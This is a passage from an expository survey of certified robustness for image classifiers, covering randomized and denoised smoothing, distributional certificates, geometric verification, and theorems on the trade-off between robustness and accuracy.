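To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible base classifier. The votes show only that f returns class A on at least a share p of the noise around x. Many functions have this property, and the certificate must hold for the one that returns A least often around the altered image x + δ.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, identifies that function. It returns A at the points that are most likely under the noise around x relative to the noise around x + δ, and it stops once those points make up a share p. For Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst function is therefore a flat cut through the space of images, at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x, with A on the near side. Moving the image by δ brings it closer to the cut, and the share of A falls to

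Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This lower bound is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the certified radius, σ·Φ⁻¹(p). In the example, the probability of "dog" is at least 91% after a change of size 0.5, 63% after a change of 1.0 and 50% after a change of 1.16.

The same argument shows that the guarantee is tight. For any change larger than R, there is a base classifier that satisfies the probability bounds but for which the predicted class loses the vote, so improving the formula requires more information about f.

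A later proof uses the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability under the noise has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. In the example, this value starts at 2.326 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the input must move at least 1.16 before the value reaches 0, where the probability is one half.

### Results on ImageNet

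An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves it a straight-line distance of about 194, more than 160 times the radius in the example. An ordinary network is not trained on such noisy pictures and often misclassifies them, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base network on noisy images. They certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. SmoothAdv, also from 2019, trains the base network on adversarial examples computed against the smoothed classifier. It reached 56% at that radius with a clean accuracy of 65%, according to figures collected in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022).

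Both methods need a specially trained network, but denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it still applies when f is a denoiser followed by a classifier. The first version, from 2020, used a custom denoiser and reached a certified accuracy of only 33% at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues replaced it with a publicly available diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. Such a model trains on inputs of the form √α·x + √(1 − α)·η, where η is standard Gaussian noise and α falls as the noise increases. The researchers picked the step at which (1 − α)/α equals σ², scaled the noisy image by √α and denoised it once. Without retraining either model, they reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 82.8%.

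The jump from 49% to 71.1% on ImageNet has at least two causes, better denoising and better classifiers. Carlini and colleagues trained several denoisers on CIFAR-10 and found that training on many noise levels improves results even at a single level. At σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier correctly classified 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% of those cleaned by one trained on the full range. Their classifier was also trained on extra data. On CIFAR-10, a pretrained classifier reached 63.0% at radius 0.5, while a smaller one trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 55.7%.

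At radius 3.0 the diffusion method did worse than SmoothAdv. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser sometimes turns a very noisy picture into a clean picture of something else. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) retrained the classifier to address this. The denoised image equals the original plus σ times the denoiser's error in estimating the noise, so they searched for noise that makes this error as misleading as possible and trained the classifier on the results.

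The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (2019) | 49 (67) | 29 (57) | 19 (44) | 12 (44) |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 56 (65) | 37 (54) | 27 (40) | 20 (40) |
| Custom denoiser (2020) | 33 (60) | 6 (38) | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71.1 (82.8) | 38.1 (77.1) | 29.5 (60.0) | 13.1 (60.0) |
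| Diffusion denoiser, retrained classifier (2025) | 74 (79) | 56 (79) | 40 (68) | 29 (68) |

Each entry uses the noise level that worked best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. For the 19% at radius 2.0, Cohen and colleagues' own table lists σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57%. This cannot be right, because σ = 0.5 cannot certify any radius beyond 1.9. Carlini and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 44%, which matches the classifier with σ = 1.0.

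The figures in the last row are imprecise because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The difference between 74% and 71.1% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 29% and 13.1% is too large for chance to explain. They also ran the 2022 method with their own classifier, and it certified 13% of images at radius 3.0. Retraining on randomly denoised images raised this to 22%, and their targeted noise raised it to 29%.

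It is hard to say which recent method is best. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to discard misleading denoised images before retraining, and claims the best results among denoised smoothing methods at every radius. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained one network as both denoiser and classifier. They report certified accuracy on average 5.3% higher than that of Carlini and colleagues, and up to 11.6% higher at larger radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues also claim the best results, but on ImageNet they compared their method only with the 2022 method.

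### Choosing the noise level

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is 88.6% accurate without smoothing. Smoothing lowered its clean accuracy to 82.8% with σ = 0.25, 77.1% with σ = 0.5 and 60.0% with σ = 1.0. With σ = 0.25, it certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1.0, while with σ = 1.0 it certified 50.0% and 42.0% at the same radii.

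*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that smoothing with random noise shrinks decision regions and makes accuracy uneven across classes.

One remedy is to choose σ separately for each image. The proof assumes a fixed σ, so this is unsafe without further precautions, because an attacker might alter the image in a way that changes σ. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, showed that σ only has to stay constant within the certified region. They use one smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify the choice, and a second to classify the image with that σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii, and their error probabilities add. Sun and colleagues report that this takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing and improves ImageNet results by 8.6%,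 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

### Computing time and false certificates

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Using a diffusion model, Carlini and colleagues could process 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second. At that speed, processing 100,000 noisy copies of one image takes about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images takes two weeks on one GPU for each noise level. Lei and colleagues found that an older method, which denoises in many steps, took 52 minutes for one ImageNet image with only 10,000 copies.

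Everyday use takes less time than these certification runs, since prediction requires far fewer votes. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier took 0.15 seconds and reached 65% accuracy on ImageNet. The runs are also independent, so many processors can share them. Lei and colleagues report that the single network they trained reduces the computation per run by a factor of 85 on average compared with diffusion-based methods.

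In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the noisy runs with a calculation. They approximate the network near the image by a linear function, work out how the noise would spread its scores, and draw the votes from a simple distribution fitted to that spread. This reduced the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold, and by up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. But the confidence bound covers only the random draws from the fitted distribution, so the certificate also depends on how well that distribution matches the network's real behaviour under noise. Lin and colleagues give a theoretical argument that their certificates are valid. Standard smoothing does not need this argument because it counts real votes.

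Standard smoothing still has a small chance of issuing a false certificate. With an error probability of 0.001, a service that certifies a million images could issue up to 1,000 false certificates on average. Lowering the error probability shrinks the certified radius only slightly. In the "dog" example, an error probability of one in a million would reduce the radius from 1.16 to about 1.15.

### The limit in high dimensions

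As in the earlier CIFAR-10 example, an ℓ2 certificate covers only small ℓ∞ changes. For an image with d values, an ℓ2 radius of R covers ℓ∞ changes up to R/√d. For an ImageNet picture, √d is about 388, so the radius of 1.16 covers ℓ∞ changes up to about 0.003. That is about three-quarters of 1/255, so the certificate does not cover changing every pixel value by one step on the usual 0–255 scale.

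Certifying robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be above 3, more than three times the range from black to white. That much noise would hide nearly all the detail in the picture.

A better formula for Gaussian noise cannot help, because Cohen and colleagues proved that the set of changes covered by the probability bounds is exactly an ℓ2 ball. Changing the shape of the noise does not help much either. Suppose the noise is symmetric and independent in each value, with standard deviation σ. Consider a base classifier that looks only at the average of all the values and returns A if this average has risen by less than ε. Averaging reduces the noise to σ/√d, but an attacker who raises every value by ε raises the average by the full ε. The classifier can therefore return A almost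 always on the original image and still lose the vote on the altered one. With Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random variable strays far from its mean, this example shows that no certificate based on the bound p alone can exceed

ε = (σ/√d)·√(p/(1 − p)).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 this is 0.013, or about 3/255, so other noise of this kind could improve on the Gaussian result by a factor of about four at most. Researchers call the problem a "curse of dimensionality", a phrase from the title of a paper cited by *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022).

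σ can grow with the resolution because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images remain recognisable under more noise. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels turns a 224 × 224 image into a 56 × 56 one and divides the noise by four. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times the σ, which gives it four times the ℓ2 radius. But √d is also four times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same, and higher resolution does not help it reach 8/255.

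These limits concern the worst base classifier consistent with the votes. A classifier that looks only at average brightness is unlike any network people train for ImageNet, and a real smoothed network may well be more robust than we can prove from its votes. Showing this would require information about the network beyond the votes.

The noise can also differ between directions. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), such asymmetric noise can certify regions that extend further in some directions than in others. This helps if the network tolerates larger changes in the longer directions, but an ℓ∞ attacker may change every pixel.

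### Which classifier the guarantee covers

A deterministic proof applies to the trained network itself, while a smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The certificate gives no guarantee if the base network f is deployed instead, because f may misclassify images inside the certified radius, or even the original image, as long as it misclassifies few of the noisy copies.

Each decision by g requires running f many times, and the result is still only an estimate. Cohen and colleagues' prediction program abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius that reduces the winning class to slightly over half of the votes. g's answer stays the same, but the program will often abstain. In a system that must decide, such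 as one that drives a car, frequent abstentions could be a serious failure.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that smoothing works with almost any model, whereas bound propagation requires substantial changes to training and limits the choice of architecture. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing on CIFAR-10 with a deterministic method that trains a network to be easy to certify. With the same small architecture, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. Smoothing can also use a larger base network, and with one it certified more images at every radius.

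*Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) puts the largest radii at about 3 for smoothing and about 0.5 for deterministic networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. This comparison leaves out accuracy, and the ImageNet methods in the table certified only between 12% and 29% of images at radius 3. Deterministic certificates are still a good option when the network is small, a decision has to be fast, or an ℓ∞ guarantee is required.

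## Guarantees when the whole data distribution shifts

The certificates described so far each cover one input. People who deploy a network often need a guarantee about its average performance after the data change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a network trained on summer photographs has to work in winter. A distributional certificate bounds the average loss or error rate on every data distribution within distance ρ of the original. Training a network to keep this worst-case average low is called distributionally robust optimisation.

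A distributional certificate does not protect any particular image. Suppose its budget ρ allows an average change of 0.1 per image. An attacker can leave 90 images out of 100 alone and move the other ten by 1.0 each. If all ten become adversarial examples, accuracy falls by ten percentage points, even if a verifier has certified every image at radius 0.1. The distributional certificate has to cover this uneven attack as well as one that moves every image by 0.1.

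### The cost of moving a distribution

If two distributions are pictured as heaps of sand, the Wasserstein distance between them is the least average work needed to move the grains of one heap so that they form the other. For images, the transport cost c(z, z₀) is the work needed to change z₀ into z. It is commonly set to the squared straight-line distance between the images, or to infinity if the label changes.

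Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, used this distance to bound the average loss. For any γ ≥ 0,

worst average loss within distance ρ ≤ γρ + average of φ(z₀),

where φ(z₀) = max over z of [loss(z) − γ·c(z, z₀)].

φ(z₀) is the worst loss an attacker can cause from z₀, after paying a price of γ per unit of cost. The bound has a short proof. By definition, loss(z) is at most φ(z₀) + γ·c(z, z₀) for every pair of points. Averaging this over the cheapest plan for moving the original data to the shifted data makes the last term at most γρ.

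If γ = 2, ρ = 0.1 and φ averages 0.35 over the data, the average loss is at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.55 on every distribution within the radius. A higher γ raises the first term but can lower the second. If the loss and the cost are continuous, the lowest bound over all γ equals the worst-case average loss within the radius.

A respectable guarantee on the average loss can be a very weak guarantee on accuracy. The usual training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A misclassified image has a p of at most 1/2 and therefore a loss of at least 0.69. An average loss of 0.55 is thus consistent with errors on up to 79% of images.

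### Why ReLU networks cause trouble

The bound is valid only if φ is the true maximum; if the search misses it, the bound is too low. Sinha and colleagues therefore require a smooth loss, one whose gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. If γ is at least L, the squared-distance penalty outweighs any upward curve in the loss. The penalised loss then has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds.

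ReLU networks break this condition because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so no finite L exists. For example, if the loss is ReLU(z), γ is 2 and z₀ is −0.1, the loss and the penalty are both flat at z₀, so gradient ascent starting there never moves and returns φ = 0. The true maximum is at z = 0.15, where the value is 0.15 − 2 × 0.25² = 0.025. Raising γ does not help, because gradient ascent still fails in the same way from starting points closer to zero. The duality bound still holds for ReLU networks, but Sinha and colleagues proved that computing φ for them is NP-hard. They suggest smooth alternatives such as the exponential linear unit.

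Sinha and colleagues used that unit to train an MNIST network that kept at least 99% accuracy on unchanged test images, but the penalised loss was provably single-peaked for only 98% of the training images. The certificate also needs an average over the true distribution. Researchers have only a sample from that distribution, so the full version adds an error term that shrinks as the sample grows. Sinha and colleagues left this term out of their plots and acknowledged that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical use. Applying the bound to a test set avoids the error term, but then the bound covers only shifts of that test set.

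### One noisy copy per image

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, need no smoothness because they add noise to the input. Ordinary randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies, whereas their model classifies just one. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the chances of a correct answer on two images at distance t differ by at most 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1. This curve flattens as t grows, so an attacker cannot beat the bound by concentrating the changes on a few images. If images move by ρ on average (this time without squaring the distance), accuracy falls by at most

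2Φ(ρ/2σ) − 1.

For σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.25, accuracy can fall by at most about 20 percentage points, so a model with 80% accuracy on noisy versions of the original images would keep at least 60%.

The noise can also act on a transformation instead of on the pixels. A hue shift turns every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel. If the model first turns each image by a random angle from the full circle, the original and shifted images produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so the size of the shift doesn't matter. Kumar and colleagues used this method to certify 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under every hue shift. Keeping one random colour channel gave 87.1% under every rescaling of the red, green and blue channels. The model loses information, however, since it can no longer tell green grass from purple grass. Computing a certificate for the whole distribution took about 25 seconds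 with 100,000 noisy samples, as many as Cohen and colleagues used to certify a single image.

### Counting how the mix changes

The Hellinger distance H ignores how far images move and compares how likely each one is under the two distributions:

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(z)·Q(z)), summed over all z.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derived a bound that needs only the network's original error rate e. For every distribution within Hellinger distance h, as long as h² ≤ 1 − √e,

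error rate ≤ e + 2h(1 − h²)·√(2 − h²)·√(e(1 − e)) + h²(2 − h²)(1 − 2e).

With e = 5% and h = 0.1, the bound is 12.9%. It cannot be lower, because reweighting the data so that misclassified images make up 12.9% of it produces a distribution at a distance of exactly 0.1.

For shifts of a known type, the bound can be far too pessimistic. Removing one of CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes is a shift of 0.227, for which the formula allows an error rate of 27% because it has to cover every shift of that size. But if the network's errors on the other nine classes stay the same, its error rate cannot exceed 5%/0.9, or 5.6%. When Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes of class frequencies on CIFAR-10 and on Yelp, a set of written reviews, the bounds held but were clearly loose.

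The bound was much tighter on a coloured version of MNIST. The digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red in the training data, and the colours were swapped in the test data. The network learned to rely on colour, so mixing in swapped images raised its error rate almost as fast as the bound allows.

Because the method treats the network as a black box, Weber and colleagues could apply it to a large modern classifier on ImageNet. They also compared it on artificial data with Sinha and colleagues' certificate, which soon became useless as the shift grew. This comparison favors the Hellinger method because the shifted data still overlapped with the original. But if a new camera slightly tints every picture, every new picture may differ from every old one, which would make the Hellinger distance 1 however faint the tint. Kumar and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance for this reason.

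### Rotation, scaling and blur

Rotating a picture by a few degrees can change many pixels by a large amount, but a verifier can use the fact that the rotation has only one parameter, the angle. Each certificate covers a single image, but together the certificates give a distributional guarantee. If a verifier certifies 70% of a test set for all rotations of up to 5 degrees, accuracy on that set is at least 70% however anyone rotates the images within that limit.

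Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present Super-DeepG, a method that handles rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. The method bounds each pixel's value between two straight lines as the angle changes. To find the lower line, it computes the pixel's value at sampled angles, fits a line below those values, then lowers the line enough to be valid between the samples.

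The size of this correction depends on how fast the gap between pixel and line can change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the range is 10 degrees wide and the gap is 0.02 in the middle and changes by at most 0.005 per degree. The gap could fall to 0.02 − 5 × 0.005 = −0.005 at the ends, so the line has to move down by 0.005. If the method splits the range in two and finds a gap of 0.02 in the middle of each half, the gap cannot fall below 0.02 − 2.5 × 0.005 = 0.0075, and the line can stay where it is. Once the lines are set, a verifier such as CROWN bounds the margin over all pictures between them.

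An earlier method, DeepG, solved a linear program for every pixel and split the range step by step. Super-DeepG replaces both steps with fixed formulas that run on GPUs. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues report the same precision at up to 526 times the speed, and significant results on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with networks that had no special training for geometric changes. The proof covers rotations computed by interpolating between pixels, which produce a somewhat different picture from the one a tilted camera would record.

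Smoothing can handle blur, which Super-DeepG does not. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues requires that two transformations in a row be equivalent to a single one whose parameters are the sum of theirs. Gaussian blur has this property, apart from rounding and edge effects, because blurring with variance 1 and then 2 is the same as blurring with variance 3. If a model first blurred each image by a random variance between 0 and 4, extra blur with an average variance of 1 could lower its accuracy by at most 25 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues did not test blur, so it is unclear how accurate such a model would be without the extra blur.

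### Random changes instead of the worst one

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network's decision stays correct after a random change to the input, drawn from a stated distribution. Sampling can give a lower bound on this probability. For example, if a network correctly classifies 1,000 randomly altered copies of an input, the probability is at least 99.3%, with 99.9% confidence. Unlike a smoothing certificate, which applies to a smoothed version of the network, this bound applies to the network itself. It does not rule out adversarial examples.

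*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models and seven datasets. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for changes drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball. The robustness scores are sampled estimates and cover only images that the network classifies correctly when unchanged. The last two columns multiply these scores by clean accuracy, so that images the network misclassifies when unchanged count as failures.

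| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Random changes, radius 0.03 | Random changes, radius 0.12 | All images, 0.03 | All images, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 47.1 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| With uniform noise | 94.2 | 0.1 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 93.3 | 66.4 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 49.5 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 83.5 | 79.5 |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.4 | 46.5 | 99.7 | 95.5 | 86.1 | 82.4 |

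Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", whereas training on random changes does little against attacks. The second claim is well supported. "For free" is harder to accept, because at radius 0.03 the adversarially trained network gets fewer images right overall than the ordinary one. They leave out misclassified images because a network that is reliably wrong is not robust in any useful sense. That is reasonable, but one of the papers they cite in support would score such images as 0, and scoring them that way gives the last two columns. At radius 0.12, adversarial training scores much higher with either method. The hybrid method, which trains on adversarial examples chosen for this purpose, does slightly better, but takes 160 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for adversarial training and 3 for ordinary training.

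### Nobody knows the radius

The distance between the original and shifted distributions is unknown in practice, so the user has to assume a maximum distance, or radius. If the true distance is larger than this radius, the guarantee does not apply, and if the radius is very large, the bound may be useless. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the Hellinger distance from data "remains largely an open problem".

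Recent work still leaves the user to decide how large a shift to guard against. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a verifier's bound on a network's sensitivity to bound the network's average loss under shifts within a given radius, which is either prescribed or estimated from data with a safety margin. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) studies conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set a threshold that new cases rarely exceed. The paper assumes a limit on the shift and adds that limit to the threshold, which makes the results more conservative.

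Estimating a Wasserstein radius takes a lot of data. According to *Concave Certificates* (2026), the radius needed to cover sampling error alone shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n) for N examples in n dimensions. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, going from one image to 50,000 shrinks this factor by less than half a percent. This rate is a worst case, and real images probably vary along far fewer dimensions. Even so, a user who can collect labelled images from the new setting hardly needs to estimate the radius, since 1,000 of them are enough to measure accuracy directly to within about 3 percentage points.

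The certificates are more useful before any new data exist. A user can set the highest acceptable error rate and compute how large a shift the network can tolerate. The Hellinger bound guarantees that a network with a 5% error rate will keep its error rate below 10% up to a distance of about 0.068, roughly the distance between a 50:50 mix of two classes and a 60:40 mix. A clinic may be able to judge whether its mix of patients will change by more than that, but a change in weather is much harder to quantify.

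Corruption benchmarks avoid the problem by fixing a list of changes, such as noise, blur and simulated fog, and measuring accuracy on altered test images. The score is the accuracy the network achieved on those images, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound that may be far below the actual accuracy. But a network can do well on every listed corruption and still fail on an unlisted one, or on fog and blur together. A certificate covers every shift in its set, including those an attacker chooses, provided someone can define the set. Kumar and colleagues doubt that their own distances are suitable for weather.

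## Theorems on the conflict between robustness and accuracy

Networks trained to resist attacks usually classify fewer unchanged images correctly than ordinary networks do. This loss of accuracy may come from the training methods, in which case better methods could remove it, or from the classification problem itself. Theorists have proved results that support each view, and these results do not contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions about the data.

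### A problem with an unavoidable conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature equals η·y plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The attacker can change every feature by up to ε.

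As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 weak features, η is 0.2, p is 0.9 and ε is 0.4. The sign of a single weak feature gives the right label only 58% of the time. Averaging all 100 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1, so the average lies two standard deviations on the correct side of zero and has the right sign 97.7% of the time. The attacker then shifts every weak feature by 0.4 towards the wrong label. This puts the average two standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 90% accurate with or without the attack, because a change of 0.4 cannot turn +1 into a negative number.

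Combining all 101 features in the best possible way raises clean accuracy to 98.8%, but accuracy under attack is then only 6.7%. No cleverer design avoids this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ·p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.9, robust accuracy is at most nine times the clean error. The attacker can make the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, so a classifier can resist only by following the strong feature when the weak ones contradict it. This gives the right answer under attack whenever the strong feature is right, which happens 90% of the time, but causes an error on unchanged data whenever the strong feature is wrong, which happens 10% of the time. The factor of nine is the ratio of these two probabilities.

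The theorem covers every classifier, and more training data would not remove the conflict. It requires an imperfect strong feature and an attacker with ε ≥ 2η. If ε were only 0.1, averaging the weak features would still give 84% accuracy under attack. But the required ε shrinks as the number of weak features grows. With 10,000 of them and η = 0.02, averaging gives the same 97.7% accuracy without an attack and 2.3% under an attack with ε = 0.04.

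A second theorem concerns training a support vector machine, a standard type of linear classifier, and assumes η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975. Minimising the ordinary loss over this distribution gives more than 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% under an attack with ε ≥ 2η. Minimising the loss under attack gives an accuracy of p both with and without the attack, for any ε below 1. So ordinary training can fail to find a reasonably accurate, robust classifier even when it uses the whole distribution.

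To see whether real data behave similarly, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while robust training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the more strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. These results fit the model well, but they cover only linear classifiers of handwritten digits.

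### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error, which is one minus the true robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unchanged inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lies within ε of its decision boundary, so an allowed change can alter the answer. In the example above, the classifier that averages the weak features has a natural error of 2.3% and a boundary error of 95.4%. The classifier that uses only the strong feature has a natural error of 10% and no boundary error.

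The equation holds for every classifier, so it does not by itself imply a conflict. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with inputs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, whose labels alternate between successive intervals of length ε. A classifier that labels every interval correctly has no natural error, but an allowed change can move any input into an interval with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs "positive" has a natural error of 50% and the same robust error. This example is less persuasive than the one from Tsipras and colleagues, because the attacker changes the true label as well as the classifier's output. Researchers normally assume that the changes allowed in image benchmarks are too small to alter the true label.

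The decomposition is more useful as a guide to training. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, minimises the average of

φ(f(x)·y) + max over allowed x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ).

Here the sign of f(x) is the decision, and φ is a loss such as max(0, 1 − a). The first term penalises disagreement with the label. The second penalises disagreement between the scores of the original and altered inputs, and does not use the label. If an allowed change flips the decision, f(x)·f(x′) is negative and the second term is at least 1, so its average is at least the boundary error. A lower λ gives more weight to robustness. In the example with alternating labels, a very low λ produces the classifier that always outputs "positive", while a very high λ produces the one that follows the intervals.

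Their theorem assumes two classes and a loss with φ(0) ≥ 1 for which minimising the average loss also leads to the most accurate classifier. It bounds, for every data distribution, how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error. The bound adds the average of the second term to a quantity that grows as the first term rises above its minimum. A companion theorem shows that no better bound of this form holds for all distributions, because some distribution comes arbitrarily close to it. Neither theorem shows that a trade-off is unavoidable for photographs. In practice, TRADES reached about 57% accuracy under attack, compared with at most 47% for the defences that Athalye and colleagues had examined.

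### Enough data for accuracy but not for robustness

A training set can be too small to find a classifier that is both robust and accurate, even when one exists. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two classes of d-dimensional inputs, with means θ and −θ and normal noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate.

Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, σ is 5 and ε is 0.25 (again invented numbers). A learner with a single training example (x, y) can use y·x as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights contain the true pattern plus a lot of noise. On unchanged test inputs the noise mostly cancels, and accuracy is over 99.9%. But an attacker shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, where nothing cancels. The noisy weights are on average about four times as large as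 the true ones, so accuracy under attack falls to just under half. Averaging y·x over four training examples halves the noise and raises accuracy under attack above 99.9%.

The general result assumes that θ has length √d and that σ is proportional to the fourth root of d. One example is then enough, with high probability, for a clean error of at most 1%. For a robust error of at most 1%, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough when ε is between about d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound for θ drawn at random, so that the learner has no prior knowledge of the pattern. With fewer examples than a constant times ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, no better than always giving the same answer. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, states that smooth robust models also need more parameters.

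The value of √d is 28 for an MNIST image and 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, but the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so these values can't be converted into a number of training images. The experimental evidence is consistent with a shortage of data. An adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

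The shortage also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every value is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each value to +1 or −1 before classification removes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for robustness too. MNIST resembles this model because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a rounding step to an MNIST network made it nearly as robust at ε = 0.1 as the best network known at the time.

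### Classes that lie far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each image and the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found. The last column is half the smaller distance, which is the largest radius at which no two differently labelled images can be turned into the same picture.

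| Dataset | Usual radius | Between training images | From test to training images | Largest radius without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The usual radius is well inside the limit on every dataset once a handful of SVHN and Restricted ImageNet images are excluded. Yang and colleagues left out these images, which were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. On CIFAR-10, the limit is 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual radius of 8/255.

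One theorem states that if any two possible inputs from different classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at radius r. The classifier measures the distance from an input to each class and picks the nearest. A picture of a cat has distance 0 from the class of cats and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a cat. Dividing the distances by r also gives smooth class scores with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.

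Yang and colleagues reply that the artificial distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues violates this assumption. Its strong feature is sometimes wrong and its normally distributed noise is unbounded, so examples of the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together. They also cite two studies that found a lower bound of zero on the robust error of any classifier on standard datasets at typical radii.

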